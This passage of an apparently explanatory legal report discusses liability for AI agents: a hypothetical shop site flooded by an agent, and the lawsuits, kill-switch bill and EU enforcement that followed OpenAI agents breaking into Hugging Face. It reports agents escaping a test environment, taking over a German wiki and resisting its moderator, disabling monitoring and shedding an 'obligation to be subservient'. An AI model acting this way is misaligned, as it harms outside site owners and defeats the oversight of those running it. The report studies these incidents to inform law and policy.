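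The shop's strongest point is the lack of care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for whether someone should have taken a precaution:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose the developer needs 24 hours, at $100 an hour, to write and test a per-site limit, for a total of $2,400. Suppose also that 10,000 firms use the agent, and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of taking a site like the lamp shop's offline for a day. On average, there would be five outages a year, and the expected loss would be 5 × $2,700 = $13,500. The developer should have written the limit, even if it would have prevented only half of the outages. A court would also have to consider the cost to customers whose jobs would run more slowly, which these figures leave out.

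The same formula gives a different result for the research firm, which would have spent an hour and $100 adding its own limit to avoid an expected loss of $1.35 ($2,700 ÷ 2,000). This fits the argument that the developer can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. But if the shop emails the firm two hours into the outage, the harm is already happening. Stopping the agent would take a few minutes and prevent much of the remaining loss, so the firm could hardly defend ignoring the email.

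Courts rarely put figures into the formula, and juries mostly ask what a reasonable person would have done. A developer might argue that other agents also lack limits. Hand dealt with a similar defence in a 1932 case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the owners pointed out that few tugs had them. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

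The shop also has to prove who caused the outage. Its server logs show internet addresses, so it may need the hosting company's help or a court order to find the firm. If several companies' agents overloaded the site together, proving the cause would be harder. A defendant could argue that the shop should have stored copies of its pages. In most states that argument, if accepted, would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

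The claim is most likely to fail because the shop lost only money. Many US states don't allow a negligence claim for financial loss unless the claimant also suffered an injury or property damage. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and nearby businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims in 2019, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who had lost income could sue.

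The lamp shop can reply that its case doesn't have this difficulty, because the agent visited one particular business and took it offline. California also makes exceptions when the two sides have a "special relationship". In 1979 its Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a builder whose delays had disrupted its business, although the builder's contract was with the airport's owner. It is uncertain whether an agent's visit creates such a relationship. New Jersey law is more favorable to such claims. Its Supreme Court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical accident in a nearby rail yard forced it to evacuate its terminal.

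The shop could also argue that the outage was property damage. But the server works normally once the flood stops, and it may belong to a hosting company.

### Trespass to a computer

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with somebody's movable property, and American courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally used or interfered with the property without permission and harmed it. The defendant needn't have intended the harm, so the research firm couldn't avoid liability by saying it only wanted prices. The economic loss rule is also much less of an obstacle, because it mainly restricts claims for unintentional wrongs.

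Courts have disagreed about how much harm to a computer is enough to support a claim. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay sued a company that copied its auction listings for a price-comparison site. The company's crawler sent 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day, about one per second, which was at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop, although eBay had not shown that its site had slowed down. He reasoned that if he allowed one such crawler, others would follow, and together they could overload the site.

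The California Supreme Court applied a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees over almost two years. The court ruled for him by four votes to three because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. The time that employees spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as harm to the computers. The majority accepted that a real threat of impairment could be enough, and it explained the eBay decision on that basis.

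The lamp shop meets even the stricter test because its website was down for a day. A wiki moderator who spent weeks deleting agents' edits probably would not. The edits on the German wiki hardly strained its server, and *Hamidi* suggests that a California court would not count the moderator's time as harm.

The research firm's best defence is that the shop permitted its requests. A shop that puts its pages on the public web invites people to read them, and the firm could argue that this invitation covered every request. The shop would reply that no reasonable person would think it covered 3.5 million requests in a day. The shop's reply would be stronger if it had asked for a slower pace in robots.txt or had told the firm to stop.

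The shop may also lack the right to sue if it rents space on a server that the hosting company owns and controls. Suing the developer for trespass would be even harder, because the developer only supplied the software. If the firm asked for lamp prices in general and the agent chose this shop by itself, the firm could deny that it meant to use this shop's server.

A Californian court may soon have a chance to apply these rules to an AI company. Reddit has sued Anthropic over the collection of Reddit users' posts to train Claude, and its claims include trespass to chattels. Crowell & Moring's *Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* explains that Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. A federal judge disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to the state court without deciding whether Anthropic had trespassed.

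### What a computer-crime claim requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Robert Morris for his 1988 worm, also lets victims sue. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, list the provisions most likely to matter for agents. One covers a person who knowingly sends code or commands and intentionally causes damage, and another covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage.

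Damage under the Act includes making a system unavailable, which is the shop's strongest point. In 2011 a federal appeals court heard a homebuilder's case against a labour union whose calls and emails had clogged the builder's phones and inboxes. The judges accepted that this could be damage, and allowed the claim because the builder had alleged that the union meant to cause it. They rejected a second claim, for unauthorised access, because anyone may phone or email a company. The lamp shop would probably lose on both grounds, since nobody meant to take its site down and anyone may visit it.

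Cohen and colleagues suggest a way round the first problem for cases like the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, asks it to exploit security holes and leaves it a path to the internet. This is persuasive about the damage, but that provision also requires somebody to have intended the unauthorised access. They cite a 2021 case in which Porsche unintentionally damaged a customer's car by sending it a software update, and a court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars, while OpenAI says nobody chose Hugging Face as a target.

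Two other rules in the Act would block the lamp shop's claim. A business that sues over an outage normally needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the shop reaches only $4,200 even if it counts all of its missed sales. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, so the shop can't use it against a developer who forgot to include a limit.

A written objection could help a flooded third party's claim. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 appeals court ruling for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that logged in to Facebook accounts with its users' permission. The court held that the company's continued access was unauthorised once Facebook had told it to stop. But Facebook's pages were behind a login, and in a 2022 case about LinkedIn, the same court doubted that the ban on unauthorised access applies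 to pages that anyone can read.

### How far *Amazon v. Perplexity* reaches

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled that order. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

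The decision depended on how the assistant works. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the opinion's description. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out.

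The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges held that this means a person or an organisation, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, through the user's own machine. They also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. When a criminal law is unclear, courts favour the reading that punishes fewer people.

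McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges kept the ruling narrow. They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and sent the case back to the district court. They limited the holding to "access" under the Act on the facts before them, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence and trespass. The lamp shop can therefore still sue for negligence and trespass. According to a footnote, Amazon may regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

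The reasoning may not carry over to agents that run in a company's cloud, as Meta's Muse mostly seems to. A court could decide that the company was accessing the sites, even though a user had set the task. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look closely at how much a software provider does for its users. Beyond some point that nobody has yet defined, the provider would become responsible for the access. He compares the ruling with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and, as he understands the facts, passed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks.

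If the market-research firm ran the agent on its own computers, the ruling suggests that the firm was the one that accessed the shop's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may protect AI developers. That protection could leave their customers exposed to lawsuits, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

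Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, failed for the same reason as its federal claim. But another part of the state law suits the lamp shop better, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission disrupts a computer service, whether or not they accessed the computer improperly. The shop could sue even if it only rented the server, and it wouldn't need $5,000 in losses. It would have to prove that the firm acted knowingly, which is probably impossible for the first hours of the flood. If the firm read the shop's email and left the agent running, the shop would have a much better case for the rest of the day.

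Intent is a similar problem in British law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so carelessly or recklessly releasing an agent may not be a crime. The Act has a separate offence that covers recklessly impairing a computer, which is closer to flooding, but it applies only if the person knew that what they were doing was unauthorised.

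### Is a missing limit a design defect?

In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts usually consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A default limit on requests to each site costs little to add and is well understood, so the shop could describe the alternative precisely. It could also argue that the developer failed to warn customers that the agent might overload small websites. In California, a bystander hurt by a defective product can sue without having bought or used it.

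The shop would still have to show that the agent is a product, because courts have traditionally treated much software as a service or as information. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI over the death of Alice Carrier, and her product liability claims include design defect and failure to warn. A ruling in her favour could help establish that an AI system is a product. The shop's main problem would remain, because product liability compensates people for injuries and damage to other property but not for lost sales alone.

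The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but businesses cannot claim compensation under it. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's free agent is exempt, while a company that sells a packaged version may be liable.

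Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses: death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If the lamp shop were a company in the EU, it would have no claim under the directive. If its owner traded as an individual, the owner could sue in principle, but not for lost sales, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

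A person who runs a wiki as a hobby might have a stronger claim. If an agent's edits destroyed pages that nobody could restore, the owner could claim for the lost data, but would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. These powers would help against an AI company, which usually holds the records of what its agents did. But if the agents only added thousands of unwanted pages and the owner deleted them, it is unclear whether the directive covers any loss.

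Businesses in the EU can still sue under each country's rules on fault, which differ in how they treat financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What AB 316 takes away from a defendant

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law as covering anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. In the lamp case, that includes the agent's developer and the research firm. The firm couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had decided on its own to write the endless program.

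AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or make companies pay for everything their agents do. The shop must still prove each part of its claim, whether for negligence, trespass or something else. A defendant may argue that its conduct didn't cause the outage or that somebody else shares the blame. The firm could blame the developer for the missing limit, and the developer could blame the firm for ignoring the shop's email.

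A defendant can also still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, which may be a good defence to a negligence claim. This will be hard to separate from the argument that AB 316 forbids, that the agent acted on its own, because both can describe the same event. The distinction matters less for ordinary floods, which are easy to foresee, than for unusual behaviour like that of the agents on the German wiki.

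### LASST's suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. The victim was Hugging Face, not LASST, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

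LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge business practices that are unfair or break another law. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime act by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". It relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

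A claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property itself. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument, allowing a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to one of the company's policies. OpenAI could still argue that explaining AI incidents to the public is LASST's normal work.

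Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" looks harder. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the allegation is that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards against hacking and to give its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI's staff also let the test continue after the warning in late June. This is good evidence of carelessness, but staff could have seen odd behaviour on OpenAI's own systems without knowing that the agents would break into somebody else's.

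The Ninth Circuit's August ruling may help LASST on a different point. If an agent is only a tool and its user is the one accessing a computer, then OpenAI was the user in July, because its own staff ran the test and no customer had set the task. State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, but they may find it persuasive.

LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. This court order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from using unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on unauthorised access would do little about accidental floods, because nobody at the company would know about them beforehand. Whitmer hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

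OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026. On 12 November, four non-profits brought a broader case under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Whitmer is one of the lawyers in that case too. California has since also sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable".

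The lamp shop could use the Unfair Competition Law too, and would have less trouble showing that it lost money. But private claimants can't get damages under that law. They can get an injunction and the return of money or property the defendant took from them, and the research firm took none from the shop. An injunction would help only if the firm planned to run the agent again.

### Why the main questions are still open

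No court appears to have decided whether an agent's developer owes a duty of care to the websites its agents visit, or whether leaving out a rate limit breaches that duty or makes the agent defective. Courts also haven't settled how to judge intent when an agent chose the target, or how to distinguish autonomy from unforeseeable behaviour under AB 316. The directive is too new for courts to have ruled on it.

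Small victims are unlikely to settle these legal questions. At $400 an hour, the lamp shop's $2,700 would pay for less than seven hours of a lawyer's time. The shop could instead sue in a California small claims court, where a company can claim up to $6,250 and neither side brings a lawyer to the hearing. That may be its best chance of getting paid, provided it can find out who ran the agent and the court has jurisdiction over that firm. But a small claims judgment doesn't bind other courts, so the next shop would have to argue the whole case again.

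Larger victims can afford to bring a test case but may prefer a private arrangement, like the University of Wisconsin's with Netgear. Several hundred small shops that suffered outages from the same agent could try to sue together and share the cost. The developer would probably object that each shop's server, losses and precautions were different. The shops would have a better chance of keeping their case joint if they focused on the fact they had in common, that the developer shipped the agent without a limit.

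## Public enforcement, regulation and technical standards

A state can bring cases that a small business can't afford to bring. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Unlike LASST, the non-profit that had sued in September, a state attorney general doesn't have to show a loss of money or property, and can seek civil penalties as well as an injunction.

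### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's complaint relies on two legal grounds. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also used. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately leaving out safeguards that its released products have. The other is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. It lets a public official ask a court to end the harm without naming everyone who suffered it.

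The case depends heavily on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task. He says it tested them anyway, in an environment they could escape, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were misusing other people's resources. No court has tested these allegations, but the late-June warning that OpenAI's staff decided not to act on gives some support to the claim about ignored or missed signs.

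Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. The figure is hard to interpret without those details, because "losing control" could mean anything from a stray post on a wiki to a break-in.

The most important passage for third parties is Bonta's argument that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This contradicts the view that anyone who puts a site on the public internet must prepare for whatever arrives. But he is writing about experiments with dangerous models, so a court could agree with him and still expect a shop to cope with a clumsy shopping agent.

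California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is also seeking civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a misleading promise about safety counted once for each of a million Californians who relied on it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The penalties would go to public funds, not to the owners of the affected websites.

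Courts have disagreed about whether promoting a harmful product can be a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. That reasoning would help OpenAI less, since its agents were running on computers it controlled. A flood that took down Wikipedia might count as a public nuisance because so many people use the site, but a flood on a wiki with a handful of readers probably would not.

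OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. His complaint has some truth, because Anthropic has disclosed that its model Claude attacked three organisations during tests. But a court needn't excuse a company because its competitors have the same problem. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though other owners didn't generally carry them either. Pusateri's point is a better argument for rules that apply to every lab than for excusing OpenAI.

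Other states have also put pressure on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that blames the break-in on a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for companies that sell access to the most powerful AI systems. Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users and shut the whole system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a single account or a "use pattern" that risked a serious incident, broke the law or violated the company's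 terms of service.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or giving it less computing power. Slowing the model would reduce some floods, because agents that take twice as long over each step send half as many requests per second. But neither slowing nor stopping the model would affect a program that an agent had already written and left running on its user's computer.

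The power to suspend a use pattern is the part of the bill most likely to help a flooded website, because a company could cut off one customer's agents without disturbing anyone else. But the bill only requires companies to have this power, not to use it when a website owner complains.

The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, about 37,000 times the lamp shop's $2,700 loss. Other kinds have no minimum damage. They include interference with a shutdown and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Agents that protected their wiki pages from a moderator might meet the loss-of-control definition.

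However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that break-in.

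The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so it can reasonably be read to mean that an agent that escapes is no longer in a red-teaming exercise. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and a company facing a fine of $2 million a day would surely argue that the exclusion still applies. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

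The bill also leaves out most small developers. It applies only to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A hobbyist running OpenClaw would have no duties, though the company that rented out the model might.

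Victims would learn little from the reports the bill requires. A company would have to report a covered incident to the department within 15 days, but the non-public information in the report would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. After a shutdown order, the company would have to notify the system's operators and users where practicable. The bill has no provision for notifying the people whose websites the system had damaged.

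In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, since otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. As introduced, a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, had since outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but had not published the text by late November.

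### The EU AI Act and its exemption for research

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, provide access to the models for testing and reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

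Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect them against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. A risk is systemic only if it has a large effect on the European market or on society, so a flood of requests that took one museum's catalogue offline for a day would probably not qualify. None of these duties limits the traffic an agent may send.

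Small sites may still benefit indirectly. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks companies should assess. A company that contained its agents better to prevent a major attack would also make it harder for them to take over a wiki.

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the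 use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

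The companies' best defence may be an exemption in the Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers both break-ins, because both happened during tests. The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption covers such cases.

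The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that breaks out of a closed test isn't taking part in a trial of that kind, so the definition seems to help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. It helps less with the German wiki that the company's agents took over. Their tasks involved looking things up on the live web, so OpenAI had chosen to run at least part of the exercise in the real world.

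The purpose of the exemption is also a good argument against applying it to agents that get out of the laboratory. Lawmakers can exempt laboratory work because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory, which is no longer true once an agent reaches a stranger's computer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that get out. But a court has to apply the words lawmakers wrote, and it may leave it to lawmakers to fix the gap.

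Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, doubts that the AI Office could do much even if the Act applies. He told MLex that the office can't remove a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. He seems to understate its powers, because Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But withdrawing a model from sale wouldn't stop a company from testing it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that wasn't for sale.

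### Who has to hear about an incident

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it in September 2026. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already published. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

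The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had already signed a standard, the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan adds that the most severe incidents must be reported within two days. But The Next Web concedes that thousands of posts on a nearly abandoned wiki don't clearly fit any of these categories. Nobody was hurt, the server kept running, and the incident mainly took up a volunteer's time.

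The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not disclose when the report had arrived. Reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, so they don't necessarily reach the public or the owner of the affected site. The moderator of the German wiki needed to know whose agents were editing it and how to have them stopped, and a confidential report to the Commission would not have provided that information.

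In the United States, no law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's law on frontier models, for example, requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Johnston wants lawmakers to expand these laws, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise.

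As promised, OpenAI published a framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In one, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, but it has made more information public than American law required, and it covers behaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security breach.

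California's lawsuit shows a weakness of voluntary reporting. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's report from October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A company that publishes its failures gives evidence to people who sue it, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that keep quiet. Legally requiring every large developer to report failures would remove this disadvantage. The law should also require developers to tell affected site owners directly, which would take little effort when the developer's logs already contain each site's address.

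Outsiders also need a way to check the reports. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. It limited the review to roughly the week of the attack and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR counted 700 attacking agents, so the review seems to have been useful, but it could not show how often similar incidents had happened at other times.

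### Security guidance for agents

None of the laws and bills above requires developers to put a request limit in an agent. The closest advice is technical and comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software weaknesses many programmers use as checklists. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "unbounded consumption", which means letting people use a model without adequate limits. OWASP says this can lead to outages, large bills and theft of the model by people who query it often enough to copy its behaviour.

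OWASP recommends rate limits, quotas for each user, time limits on long operations and monitoring for unusual use. These measures control what comes into the application, so they mostly protect its owner rather than the websites its agents visit.

OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, is more useful to third parties. Its entry on the misuse of tools covers agents that repeatedly call a costly service. It suggests capping the cost, rate or tokens for each tool, and automatically throttling the agent or revoking its access when it exceeds the cap. The entry on failures that spread between agents recommends quotas and circuit breakers. A cap of 100 page requests an hour would protect third parties even if the developer added it only to save money.

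The Australian Signals Directorate has also published guidance on agents, written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one of its scenarios, a small fault makes an organisation's agents replan and hand tasks to each other repeatedly, and the growing number of tool calls and messages strains the organisation's own system. The agencies also warn of "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up the organisation's computing power, memory or calls to outside services.

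The agencies recommend software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and monitoring that can automatically pause it when its activity departs from the usual pattern. They also say an agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and should be unable to override its hard constraints. Their advice on designing, developing and deploying agents doesn't include a quota on requests to other people's systems. A pause triggered by unusual activity could still stop a flood if the monitor counted outgoing requests. But if the agent had sent too many requests from its first day, the monitor might treat the flood as normal.

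The agencies mostly treat securing agents as an ordinary engineering problem. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure them within their existing cybersecurity programmes. But they also recommend special training and testing to catch agents that exploit loopholes. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when it needs a person's approval, which supports using fixed limits over learned restraint in the riskiest cases.

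### How voluntary advice can count in court

None of this guidance is binding. Developers can ignore OWASP's lists without breaking the law, and the agencies only "recommend" their measures. But a large customer can write the guidance into a contract, an insurer can make following it a condition of cover, and a court can order similar measures in an injunction, as California might ask a judge to do with OpenAI.

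Guidance can also help a victim prove negligence. Suppose the lamp shop sues the developer of the agent that took its site down. Its expert witness could show that OWASP had published advice on ceilings for tools before the outage and that a ceiling would have cost little. The developer would then find it hard to claim that nobody knew of the risk or how to reduce it. American courts generally allow such evidence but don't treat it as decisive, so a jury could still find that a reasonable developer would have done something else.

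The developer might object that the advice was meant to protect the agent's owner from large bills, not to protect strangers' websites. That would weaken the advice as evidence of what the developer owed the shop, but not as evidence that a limit was practical. Koster's 1993 advice to robot writers and Plonka's RFC 4085 are better evidence of a duty to outsiders, because they were mainly about sparing other people's servers. The shop's lawyer could use these older texts to show that considerate programmers limit their traffic, and OWASP's list to show how to do it in an agent.

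A developer can also use guidance in its own defence. If it shipped its agent with a usage limit on each tool and an automatic pause for unusual activity, it could argue that it had followed the best advice available. That argument would be weaker if the limit was too high ever to take effect, or if tests had shown the agent sending hundreds of requests per second to one site. Courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care, but a developer that knows of a particular danger may have to do more than the standard recommends.
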